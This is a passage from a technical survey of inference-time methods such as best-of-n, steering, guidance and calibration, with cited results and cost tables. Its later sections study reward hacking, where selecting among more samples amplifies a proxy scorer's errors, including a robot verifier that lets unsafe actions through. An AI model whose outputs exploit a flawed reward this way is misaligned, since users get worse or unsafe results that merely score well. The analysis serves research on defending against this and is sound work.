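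Best-of-n chooses better outputs here as the number of samples grows, but their scores exaggerate the improvement by a growing amount, from 0.7 at n = 4 to 1.25 at n = 16 and 1.7 at n = 64. Under reward hacking, true quality stays flat or falls as n grows.

In this example, halving every score removes the bias for any n, because an output's expected quality is half its score regardless of how many others it beat. Real scorers may make larger errors on some kinds of output than on others, so a correction fitted to ordinary samples can fail on the extreme samples that best-of-n returns. A developer can instead rate the winners with a second scorer. If its errors are independent of the first scorer's, the winners' average rating will be 1.25. Two reward models trained on the same data may share errors, which would hide part of the overstatement.

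Prompt optimization also overestimates accuracy when it picks the best of many prompts by their test scores. Suppose 30 prompts are all 70% accurate, and GEPA tests each on 100 validation tasks. If the results were independent, the best prompt would score about 79%. Testing every prompt on the same tasks makes the results less independent, which reduces the overestimate, but a developer still needs separate tasks to measure the chosen prompt's accuracy. AxBench also keeps separate tasks for evaluation when it chooses steering strengths.

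### Recovering calibrated frequencies

A best-of-n system that keeps its rejected candidates still has n ordinary samples from the base model. The developer can count how often each answer appears among them and record their log-probabilities, regardless of which candidate the scorer chose.

Estimating the base model's frequencies from samples of an altered distribution q requires weighting each sample y by p(y)/q(y), where p is the base model's distribution. If the altered model gives an answer 90% of the time and the base model gives it 60% of the time, each sample with that answer counts for 0.67 and each of the others for 4. SMC computes such weights as it runs. A developer can also compute them for a steered language model by running each text through the model with and without the steering vector.

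However, the weights can be too uneven to use. If their logarithms follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, a thousand samples carry about as much information as 18 unweighted ones. For Karan and Du's sampler at α = 4, a text one-tenth as probable as another gets a thousand times the weight. Drawing new samples from the base model is usually easier than reweighting.

Those samples measure the base model's confidence, but a new prompt or steering vector may have changed how often the answers are right. The developer therefore has to recalibrate the altered model on held-out questions with known answers, recording how often it is right at each level of confidence. In the sharpening example, this would replace a confidence of 97% with 70%. Sharpening also makes recalibration harder because it turns shares of 80% and 90% in the base model into 99.6% and 99.98%, which take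 thousands of samples to tell apart.

Recalibration can correct large errors. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time but did so only 9% to 44% of the time. Conformal prediction, which adjusts the ranges based on errors on held-out cases, brought most of these rates close to 95%.

*Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) explains that conformal prediction's guarantee holds only on average, so the ranges can still be too narrow for one kind of question and too wide for another. The held-out cases must also come from the same system, so a new prompt, steering strength or guidance strength requires recalibration.

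Selection also needs held-out data if the base model's frequencies are miscalibrated. A developer who has mapped vote shares to accuracy can keep using that mapping as long as the system returns the majority answer. If a scorer picks the answer, its choice adds information about correctness beyond the vote share, so an answer with a 30% share may be right much more or less often than 30% of the time.

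## Compute cost and results at equal budget

A developer collects held-out questions for recalibration once, and every later answer benefits from them. Best-of-16 generates sixteen candidates for every answer it returns. A fair comparison should count both setup and per-output compute. If a method uses F compute for setup and c for each output, it averages c + F/R per output over R requests.

### What each method costs

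The table counts c and latency in multiples of one ordinary output from the base model.

| Method | One-off cost | Cost per output | Extra memory | Latency | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | None, if training included blank captions | About 2 | A second image in the batch | 1 to 2 | Noise predictions |
| Guidance by reward gradient | A differentiable reward model | 3 to 5, sometimes more | Stored activations | 3 to 5, sometimes more | Gradients |
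| Token-by-token guidance | Training a value function | 1, plus value estimates | A second model | Depends on the value function | Token probabilities |
| Activation steering | Tens to hundreds of answers | About 1 | A few kilobytes | About 1 | Activations |
| Prompt optimization | Hundreds to thousands of answers | 1, plus a longer prompt | A longer prompt | About 1 | Text |
| Best-of-n | A scorer | n, plus scoring | n answers at once | 1 to n | Text |
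| MCMC (Karan and Du's sampler) | None | About 9 | Very little | About 9 | Token probabilities |
| SMC | None, or a scorer | One per particle | All particles at once | Above 1, with pauses to resample | Token probabilities |

CFG runs the network twice at each step, once with the caption and once without. A GPU can process both runs in one batch, so generation time may increase by less than the computation does.

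Computing a reward gradient requires a backward pass, which traces how each number inside the network affected the reward. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, and the network's intermediate results must stay in memory until it finishes. Jeon and Kim timed several methods on the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 with four denoising steps. An unguided image took 0.61 seconds, while one made with diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which sends the gradient back through the whole generator, took roughly 3 seconds.

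The paper's own method, RadAG, took 1.86 seconds. It changes the attention in one late block in the direction that lowers the reward, then extrapolates away from the resulting prediction, much as CFG does from the prediction without a caption. The backward pass crosses only 4 of the generator's 25 blocks, which reduces the compute needed for reward guidance, but RadAG still takes as long as generating three ordinary images.

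Applying a steering vector adds almost no compute. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it takes about 4,000 additions per token on top of roughly 16 billion operations. Most of the compute is spent beforehand, on finding the vector and its strength. Izawa and colleagues generated 200 responses to compute one vector, and AxBench's search over 14 strengths on five instructions takes another 70 responses per concept. An optimized prompt also adds little compute when used. The model reads more tokens, but it processes them in parallel and can reuse the stored results for later requests that begin the same way.

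Best-of-n multiplies the computation by n, but the samples are independent and can be generated in parallel. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, measured generation time with Google's Gemma 2 2B on one processor. Every 100 tokens took 0.32 seconds for a single answer and 1.0 seconds for best-of-16, so generating sixteen times the text took about three times as long. This time saving depends on spare capacity, because on a busy server the fifteen extra answers displace other users' requests.

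Generating answers in parallel also takes memory. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, about 131 kilobytes per token in Llama 3 8B. Sixteen answers of 1,000 tokens therefore need 2.1 gigabytes, and SMC with 64 particles of that length needs up to 8.4 gigabytes, both in addition to the 16 gigabytes for the weights.

### The price of a rare output

If the base model produces a good output with probability p, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

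n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Finding a one-in-a-hundred output with 95% confidence takes about 300 draws, and finding a one-in-a-million output takes three million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If a developer can check each output as it appears, for instance by running a program's tests, they can draw one sample at a time and stop at the first success. This takes 1/p draws on average, a third of the fixed budget, but it is slower than sampling in parallel.

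The rule applies to one prompt at a time, so applying it to an average success rate can give the wrong number of draws. Suppose a model has a 50% chance per draw of solving each problem in half of a set, and a 0.1% chance for each problem in the other half. The average is about 25%, for which the rule gives 12 draws. With 12 draws, the model solves nearly all of the first half but only about 1% of the second, where each problem needs 3,000 draws.

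The same arithmetic determines when a shifting method is worth its extra compute. If guidance triples the compute per image, the same total compute produces a third as many images, so guidance has to more than triple the share of good ones. In general, when good outputs are rare, a method that raises their probability from p to p′ and multiplies the compute per sample by c beats plain sampling if p′/c is greater than p. For a steering vector or a prompt, c is close to 1, so almost any increase in probability is worthwhile once the setup work is spread over enough requests.

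### Why length makes whole-answer selection expensive

Selection is harder for longer outputs, even when each part is easy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyzes a simplified text made of m independent pieces, with a reward equal to the average of the pieces' rewards.

Suppose each piece of a text is good with probability one half, and a developer wants at least 70% of the pieces to be good. A short text can reach 70% by luck, but in a long one good and bad pieces balance out, and the share of good pieces stays close to 50%.

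| Pieces in the text | Chance that one text reaches 70% | Texts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 6 | 16 |
| 100 | 1 in 25,000 | 76,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 130 million | 400 million |

Now suppose the developer draws two versions of each piece and keeps a good one whenever there is one. Each piece is then good with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so on average 75% of the pieces are good, however long the text is. The model generates only as much as it would for two complete texts.

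The paper proves the general version. To gain ε over the average reward by choosing among whole texts, n has to grow about as fast as exp(2mε²). If each piece has a reward of 0 or 1 and an average reward of μ, choosing piece by piece needs about

n = ln(1 − μ − ε) / ln(1 − μ)

which does not contain m. The gap does not come from a difference in the targets. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so tilting every piece separately gives the same distribution as tilting the whole text, provided the strengths match. Only the number of samples needed to approximate that distribution differs.

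In real text, the pieces depend on each other, and a sentence that looks good alone may leave no good way to continue. Choosing piece by piece also requires a meaningful score for each piece, and the scorer has to run m times as often. The result therefore shows how much a developer could gain from reliable scores for partial outputs.

### Blockwise against whole-answer selection

Son and colleagues tested a practical version of this idea. The base model generates several candidates for the next 16 tokens, a value function predicts the reward each would lead to, and the method keeps the candidate with the highest predicted reward and continues from there. This is still selection, because the base model generates every candidate, but it happens up to sixteen times in a 256-token answer.

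The goal was to make answers both helpful and harmless, so the measure was the lower of the two rewards. At each block, the method recomputes the rewards' weights and gives more weight to the lagging one. The table compares 16-token blocks with whole answers, using Gemma 2 2B and 1,024 test prompts.

| Candidates per choice | Lower reward, 16-token blocks | Lower reward, whole answers |
|---|---|---|
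| 2 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 0.80 |

Blockwise selection with four candidates per block beat best-of-16 while generating a quarter as many tokens. With 16 candidates, however, it took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about three times as long as best-of-16, because the model has to stop for scoring after every block. It also requires training a value function, which took about eight hours per pass over the data on one processor.

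The higher reward comes with a larger shift from the base model. Son and colleagues put the KL divergence at no more than 9.4 nats for four candidates per block and 3.0 for sixteen whole answers, though the usual best-of-n formula gives a tighter limit of 1.8 for the latter. Selecting among n whole answers can shift the distribution by at most ln n nats, so if the true figure for blocks is close to 9.4, matching it would take at least about 12,000 whole answers.

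The advantage was much smaller with an independent judge. GPT-4o rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and an answer won if the lower of its two ratings was higher than the base model's lower rating. Blockwise selection with 16 candidates won 59.1% of the time. Best-of-16 won 57.0% of the time with the average of the two rewards and 58.5% with the helpfulness reward alone. Much of the lead in the table may therefore reflect the reward models' scoring more than better answers.

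Shorter blocks do not always help. On a second dataset with five objectives, the gains were largest with blocks of 16 and 32 tokens. Son and colleagues suggest that the value function cannot reliably tell very short blocks apart.

### One guided image against several ordinary ones

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) directly compares guidance with selection for images. Its critic is a copy of the diffusion model with a small added part that predicts the finished image's reward as a single number. The critic reads the noisy image directly, so it does not depend on a blurry estimate of the clean image. At each denoising step, the sampler moves in the direction of the critic's gradient.

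Both image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The reward in the main test was HPSv2.1, a model that predicts which images people prefer. Best-of-n and SMC each used n images per prompt, while critic guidance produced one.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the single guided image scored higher than best-of-n. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scored lower than best-of-n but higher than SMC and an ordinary sample. Generating n guided images and keeping the best gave the highest score on both models. Dandapanthula and Boffi's work suggests that the combination helps partly because selection can choose between clusters of images when guidance cannot move a sample from one cluster to another.

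Liang and colleagues count images rather than computation when they describe a single guided image as n times more efficient than best-of-n. Each guided step runs the generator once and the critic forward and backward, so a guided image takes roughly as much compute as three ordinary ones. Combining guidance with best-of-n therefore takes about three times as much compute as plain best-of-n, and a fair test would give plain best-of-n three times as many samples.

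Training the critic also took compute. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, training generated 3,840 images in each of 300 rounds, or about 1.15 million in total. If one guided image replaced best-of-16, each request would save the compute of 13 images, and it would take almost 90,000 requests to offset generating the training images. The same training also improved the generator, so only part of that compute is attributable to the critic. A developer who was going to run this training anyway would need little extra compute for the critic.

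Jeon and Kim's results also depend on the guidance method. They included SVDD-PM, which selects among several candidates at each denoising step. The table gives average scores over 5,000 captions on the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2. The methods optimized PickScore, another predictor of human preference, as the reward, and ImageReward was a separate check.

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
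| No guidance | 22.89 | 1.07 |
| DPS | 23.03 | 1.09 |
| SVDD-PM | 23.39 | 1.14 |
| RadAG | 25.29 | 1.20 |

Selection outperformed the standard gradient method but took longer. RadAG was faster than selection and did better on both scores. With only four denoising steps, there were few opportunities for selection. The comparison does not include plain best-of-3, which would take about as long as generating one image with RadAG.

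Another use of extra computation is to search for better noise. In *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) make small random changes to the starting noise, compare the rewards of the resulting images, and use the differences to estimate which direction to move the noise in. This needs no gradients from the reward model. They then repeat the search at the few denoising steps where the image's path bends most sharply.

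With this search, the 2-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.744 on GenEval, compared with 0.652 for the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev without it. The smaller model needs about a sixth of the memory for its weights, but it may not need less computation. Judging by size alone, six runs of the small model take about as much computation as one run of the large one, and the search uses many runs.

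### Choosing a prompt and n together

A developer can also optimize a prompt and then apply best-of-n or majority voting to the answers. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura et al., 2026) shows that choosing the prompt and the selection method separately can lead to the wrong prompt. In its example, the first prompt answers one question correctly 40% of the time and another 90% of the time, while the second answers each correctly 62% of the time.

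| Prompt | One answer | Majority vote over 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 63% |
| Second | 62% | 77% |

A prompt optimizer that scores one answer per task, as GEPA does, would return the first prompt. Voting reverses the order because it turns the second prompt's 62% into a fairly reliable success and the first prompt's 40% into a likely failure, while the question at 90% has little room to improve. Best-of-n with a perfect scorer also reverses the order, and needs fewer samples to do so. With two samples, the first prompt succeeds 81.5% of the time on average and the second 85.6%.

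Mahmud and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B three hand-written prompts for competition math problems and took a majority vote over up to 16 answers. The prompt that did best with few answers fell behind another as the number of answers grew. When they tested best-of-n on helpfulness and harmlessness, the best prompt and the best n also depended on how much weight the user gave each goal.

The method treats every combination of a prompt and a value of n as a separate option. It tests the options on sample tasks, subtracts a penalty for generating the answers from each score, and discards the worse half of the options after each round. It also reuses samples, so the 32 answers drawn to test n = 32 provide sixteen tests of n = 2. The method needs only the model's text output, so it works with models offered through an API.

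Across six tasks, two of them artificial, tuning the prompt and the number of samples, n, together beat tuning them separately by up to 25% and prompt optimization without repeated sampling by up to 50%. Joint tuning found good combinations with as few as 5,000 model calls. Separate tuning, which first picked the best prompt for single answers and then chose n, was competitive on only one task. The gains from larger n shrank sharply beyond 16.

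### Paying for selection once

A developer who can change the model's weights can train it to imitate its own best-of-n output. This shifts the distribution once, during training, and avoids spending compute on selection for every prompt. The aim is for a single draw from the trained model to follow the best-of-n distribution, though this is no longer purely an inference method. Mahmud and colleagues mention two such methods, BOND and BoNBoN, and point out that they need full access to the model and do not extend to strategies unlike best-of-n.

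Similarly, Son and colleagues used blockwise selection with 16 candidates per block to generate answers to 16,000 prompts, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on those answers.

| Method | Lower reward | Wins judged by GPT-4o | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockwise selection, 16 candidates | 1.27 | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Fine-tuned model, one answer | 1.00 | 57.9% | 0.32 |

The fine-tuned model lost some of the reward but ran ten times faster, and a single answer from it scored higher than the best of 16 from the original model (0.80). Generating the training data took about as much text as 256,000 ordinary answers. Each later request saves 15 answers' worth of text, so the savings offset the data generation after about 17,000 requests, not counting the fine-tuning itself. However, the choice of reward and the strength of selection are now fixed in the weights, and changing either means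 training again. The system also no longer produces rejected candidates, whose agreement could have been used to measure confidence.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, train a model to do well when best-of-n follows, instead of replacing the selection step. If the model will get 32 attempts at a problem, a more reliable first attempt matters less than a rare approach that solves a problem the others miss. One version of the training therefore gives each correct answer the weight

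n f^(n−1) (1 − f) / (1 − fⁿ)

where f is the model's failure rate on that problem. At n = 32, the weight is almost zero for a problem that the model fails half the time, 0.40 for one it fails 95% of the time, and 0.85 at 99%. On HumanEval's programming problems, this version raised the share that Gemma 2B solved at least once in 16 attempts from 61.6% to 67.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

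For mathematics, the model was trained against the same learned scorer that picked the answer from its samples. Best-of-32 accuracy on MATH rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and single-sample accuracy rose from 22% to 26%, so one sample from the trained model was almost as accurate as the best of 32 from the original. Training with the true reward instead of the scorer's choices improved best-of-32 accuracy much less, because the model did not learn to allow for the scorer's mistakes.

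## How selection exploits a flawed reward

A scorer's mistakes do more damage as n grows. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one worthless answer in every thousand, perhaps a long, confident solution with a wrong last step, and ranks everything else correctly. Best-of-n returns a worthless answer whenever the candidates include one of these, which happens with probability

1 − 0.999^n

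If one answer in 1,000 triggers the scorer's flaw, the chance that at least one of n independent samples does so is 0.4% for n = 4, 6% for n = 64, 64% for n = 1024 and 98% for n = 4096. A developer who checks the scorer on 100 ordinary answers has about a 10% chance of seeing the flaw.

Errors in the reward are harmful mainly when they put bad outputs at the top of the ranking. If worthless answers got average scores, best-of-n would almost never return them. The winner's curse, the tendency of the selected output's score to overstate its quality, does not by itself cause output quality to decline.

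### The coverage bound

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how far best-of-n can fall short when the scorer has a given average error. They compare it with some better distribution q, such as the base model restricted to correct answers. The shortfall is the average true reward under q minus the average true reward of best-of-n. With rewards between 0 and 1, it depends on two quantities:

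ε² = E_p[(proxy reward − true reward)²]

C = E_q[q(y)/p(y)]

Here p is the base model, so ε is the scorer's typical error on ordinary outputs. C measures how much more probable the good outputs have to become, so a high C means poor coverage. If the base model is right 5% of the time, restricting it to correct answers makes each of them 20 times as likely, so C = 20.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most

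C/n + √(nε²)

once n is larger than about C ln(1/ε). The term C/n reflects the risk that the candidates include nothing as good as a typical output from q. The other term follows from the fact that selection among n samples can make no output more than n times as likely. The average squared error of the returned outputs is therefore at most nε², and their average error is at most the square root of that.

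The table uses C = 20 and ε = 0.01.

| n | C/n | √(nε²) | Limit on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 250 | 0.080 | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.316 | 0.336 |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 0.632 | 0.637 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 1.002 |

The bound is lowest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3), or about 250. At 10,000 samples it is at least 1, and no shortfall can exceed 1, so it guarantees nothing. A real scorer may do much better, since the bound allows for the case in which the scorer's errors fall on exactly the outputs that best-of-n selects.

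Raising n helps best-of-n find rarer good answers, but it also lets best-of-n amplify the scorer's errors more, which loosens the limit on how far it can fall short. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall does grow like √(nε²) on some problems. They also prove that for any choice of n, there is a problem on which best-of-n falls short by roughly ε^(2/3) or more, even with good coverage.

Other methods can do better, but only up to a point. For any method that uses only samples, their probabilities and their proxy rewards, there are problems on which it falls short by at least

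¼ √(Cε²)

which is 0.011 in the example. An average squared error of ε² leaves room for an error of √C × ε on a fraction 1/C of the outputs, here an error of 0.045 on 5% of them. If two groups of outputs get the same scores but one is really better by that much, no amount of sampling will show which. Only a better scorer, or a base model that produces good outputs more often, lowers this limit. If a developer reduces ε to an eighth, the limit also falls to an eighth, but the general guarantee for best-of-n falls only to about a quarter.

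Best-of-n comes close to the best possible guarantee when no single output has to become much more likely than the others. Questions graded right or wrong fit this description. In the example, every correct answer has to become exactly 20 times as likely. Huang and colleagues prove a tighter bound for such cases, which in the example is exp(−n/20) + √(nε²). This bound is lowest at about 90 samples, where it gives a shortfall of 0.11.

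Aminian and colleagues derive a bound that does not grow with n. It multiplies the scorer's largest error on any output, rather than its average error, by a factor that includes 1/√P, where P is the base model's probability of producing a top-scoring output. If top-scoring outputs are one in a million, 1/√P is 1,000, so the bound is informative only when they are fairly common.

### Limiting how much selection can favor an output

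Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, uses one setting for the search and another for caution. It gives each output a weight

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − t)/b)

where r is the proxy reward and b sets the degree of caution. The threshold t makes the average weight over the base model's outputs equal to 1. The target distribution is p(y)w(y), which gives the best trade between reward and the χ² divergence, a measure of distance that penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does.

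The method reaches this target by rejection sampling. It draws n outputs, scores them and calculates a threshold t. It goes through the outputs in turn, accepts each with probability (r − t)/(1 − t), and returns the first one it accepts. Suppose the base model's outputs score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 equally often, and b = 0.2. Then t is 0.4, and the acceptance probabilities are 0%, 17%, 33% and 83%. The method returns the highest-scoring output 62.5% of the time.

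No weight can exceed (1 − t)/b, which is 3 in this example, so even a badly overrated output becomes at most three times as likely. Extra samples only bring the method closer to its target, so its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. With b = ε/√C, the guarantee is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve. For the numbers in the table above, b would be about 0.002, and the method would need several hundred samples. Developers rarely know C or ε, so they have to tune b on data.

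The tilted distribution lacks this protection because its weights grow exponentially with the reward. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that it can fail to meet the same guarantee at every tilt strength. A different target distribution can therefore be safer when the reward is wrong.

They tested the method on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. For each question they generated about 20,000 answers, then drew random subsets to simulate different values of n. With the weakest scorer, a 1.4-billion-parameter model called OASST, best-of-n accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. The next table compares accuracy at n = 8,192 with that of a single sample, for OASST and for ArmoRM, the largest scorer tested.

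| Base model | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3 Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 12.1% would lower accuracy from 50% to 44%. InferenceTimePessimism prevented the losses with the weak scorer. With the strong scorer, it did not help, and it noticeably reduced Mistral's improvement.

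The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism because Huang and colleagues chose the best b for each case but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n performed about as well. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong grading, for which their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal.

### How true reward changes with n

The rise and fall in the OASST experiment is only one of several possible patterns. Khalaf and colleagues study the average true reward of outputs at each proxy rank u, which can be written g(u). Since the winner's rank has density n u^(n−1), the average true reward of best-of-n is

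∫ g(u) n u^(n−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. As n grows, the weight moves up the ranking, and the result approaches the true reward of the very highest-scoring outputs. The theorem states that this average either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. That leaves four shapes, which depend on how true reward changes at the two ends of the ranking.

| Shape | True reward near the bottom of the proxy ranking | True reward near the top | Result as n grows |
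|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises with rank | Rises with rank | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises with rank | Falls with rank | Rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls with rank | Rises with rank | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls with rank | Falls with rank | Falls |

In one of the paper's examples of reward hacking, an output's true reward g(u) is proportional to u^12(1 − u), where u is its quantile in the proxy ranking. True reward therefore peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. With the peak scaled to 1, a single sample averages 0.19. Best-of-12 raises this to 0.68, but best-of-100 reaches only 0.27 and best-of-1000 only 0.03.

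The theorem assumes that no two outputs share a proxy score, that the true reward is bounded, and that raising the setting steadily moves probability toward higher ranks, as it does for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. Allowing any bounded true reward is too broad, because the average true reward can then change direction more than once. Suppose outputs have a true reward of 1 if their proxy rank is between 0.80 and 0.95 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is 0.15 at n = 1, 0.50 at n = 8, 0.10 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, it changes direction at most once if g(u), the true reward at proxy rank u, does so at most once. The turning point can also lie below n = 1, in which case a developer who expects reward hacking sees only decline.

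A flawed proxy does not necessarily cause true reward to decline, even though Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". A scorer can misjudge many ordinary outputs without harm if true reward still rises with score among the highest-scoring outputs. On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM scored some wrong answers above some correct ones but gave its highest score to a correct answer. With enough samples, best-of-n would always answer that question correctly.

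### Tuning with true-reward data

If true reward rises and then falls, a developer needs to know where it peaks. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, estimates this from a set of outputs that have both a proxy reward and a true reward. It converts the proxy rewards to ranks and solves

∫ g(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

for n. The left side is the rate at which average true reward changes with n, so it is zero at the peak. For soft best-of-n, the method instead looks for the strength λ at which favoring high scores slightly more would neither raise nor lower the true reward. The true rewards can come from a judge model that is too expensive to run on every request.

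A rate of zero can also indicate a low point, such as the one between the two peaks in the example above. As a check, a developer can use the same data to calculate the average true reward at each setting directly. Estimates for large n depend on a few top-ranked outputs, so the data must include enough of them.

Khalaf and colleagues first generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and created a proxy that was wrong only at the top of its range, where better summaries got lower scores. Even when this error affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more samples.

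The second experiment used proxy reward models trained on preference data, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. A larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. When true reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak and avoided the later decline. When the proxy's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which returns an ordinary sample without using the proxy.

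How much soft selection helps depends on the scorer. Aminian and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B to answer prompts from a safety dataset, with a language model as the judge. With a weak scorer, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced this decline. When the scorer makes no errors, their theory gives no reason to prefer soft selection, which then only passes over better outputs.

Wang and colleagues also adjust how much the base model's own probabilities count. Their target distribution is proportional to

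p(y)^α exp(λr(y))

which combines the power distribution with the reward tilt. They choose α and λ by maximizing true reward on 200 calibration questions, and allow λ to be negative. In one test, the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 7B answered multiple-choice science questions with help from an artificial scorer of adjustable accuracy. The model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when it took its most probable answer. The calibrated combination generally did at least as well as both the model and the scorer.

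When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing, the calibrated λ became negative. A scorer that is usually wrong still helps identify answers to avoid. When α was fixed at 1 and λ could not go below zero, a setup that is essentially HedgeTune, λ fell to zero and the scorer had no effect.

This test provides little evidence about large n, because each question had at most five possible answers and the scorer erred at a fixed rate. In a test on GSM8K with up to 200 samples, Wang and colleagues scored each answer using the probabilities that four language models assigned to it. Calibrated weights usually produced steadier improvement than best-of-n, but no method helped much when the strongest of the four models generated the answers.

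### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach lowers the scores of answers unlike those the base model normally gives, since a reward model is probably less reliable on them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. Its predictions tend to be worse on unusual answers, so the squared prediction error measures unfamiliarity. The method subtracts this error, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the proxy reward and returns the candidate with the highest resulting score.

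This penalty applies to each answer separately. Yu and colleagues argue that χ² regularization is too conservative in practice because it restrains every departure from the base model, including those toward better answers.

They tested the penalty with Llama 3.2 3B as the base model and OASST as the scorer. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems, so MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, also tested whether it works on unfamiliar questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

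| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the best accuracy by about three points. On the other two benchmarks, selecting the most familiar answer without using the reward worked best, and adding the reward scores back made the results worse.

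Penalizing unfamiliar answers seems to help partly by favoring answers in the required format. The OASST reward model ranked one long, wrong solution first among 1,000 candidates, although the solution did not present the final number as instructed. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. It could also lower the rank of an unusual but correct solution, and it would have little effect on a common mistake.

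When the small network learned to predict a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the method at its best strength. A more powerful predictor also did worse, probably because it could predict the activations for unusual answers too.

### A robot with a flawed simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested selection on a simulated robot, where they could control the scorer's errors exactly. At each decision, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, proposed up to 75 short action sequences. The verifier simulated each sequence for five steps and scored it on safety and task progress, weighted equally. The robot then carried out the top-scoring sequence.

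The 60 test cases involved tasks such as moving objects near obstacles or simulated human hands, with ten runs of each. The researchers gave the verifier one of three faults: random errors of about 10 centimeters in predicted object positions, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. The faults affected only the scores, so the robot moved normally.

With a perfect verifier, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of runs that completed the task safely from 43.8% to 49.8%, and reduced the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty verifiers, safe completion still rose to 47.0% on average, but violations fell only to 9.1%, so most of the safety benefit disappeared.

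To see why, Khattar and colleagues counted "missed unsafe choices", which are selected actions that the verifier predicted would be safe but that broke a safety rule in the accurate simulator. They counted these in the 40 cases for which they had saved every candidate's score.

| Fault in the verifier | Missed unsafe choices, n = 5 | Missed unsafe choices, n = 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in object positions | 95 | 161 |
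| Arm responds too weakly | 17 | 50 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 16 | 42 |

For the position errors, the researchers replayed saved decisions with a rule that rejected every action the verifier predicted to be unsafe. The count still rose with more candidates, because the rule cannot catch a danger that the verifier fails to predict. Part of the rise may also occur because the count leaves out decisions where the rule found no apparently safe action. There were 268 of these with five candidates and none with 75.

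On some tasks, more candidates made the outcome worse. With position errors, the robot successfully handed over a soda can in 50% of runs with 5 candidates but only 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such examples after seeing the results, and each percentage comes from only ten runs.

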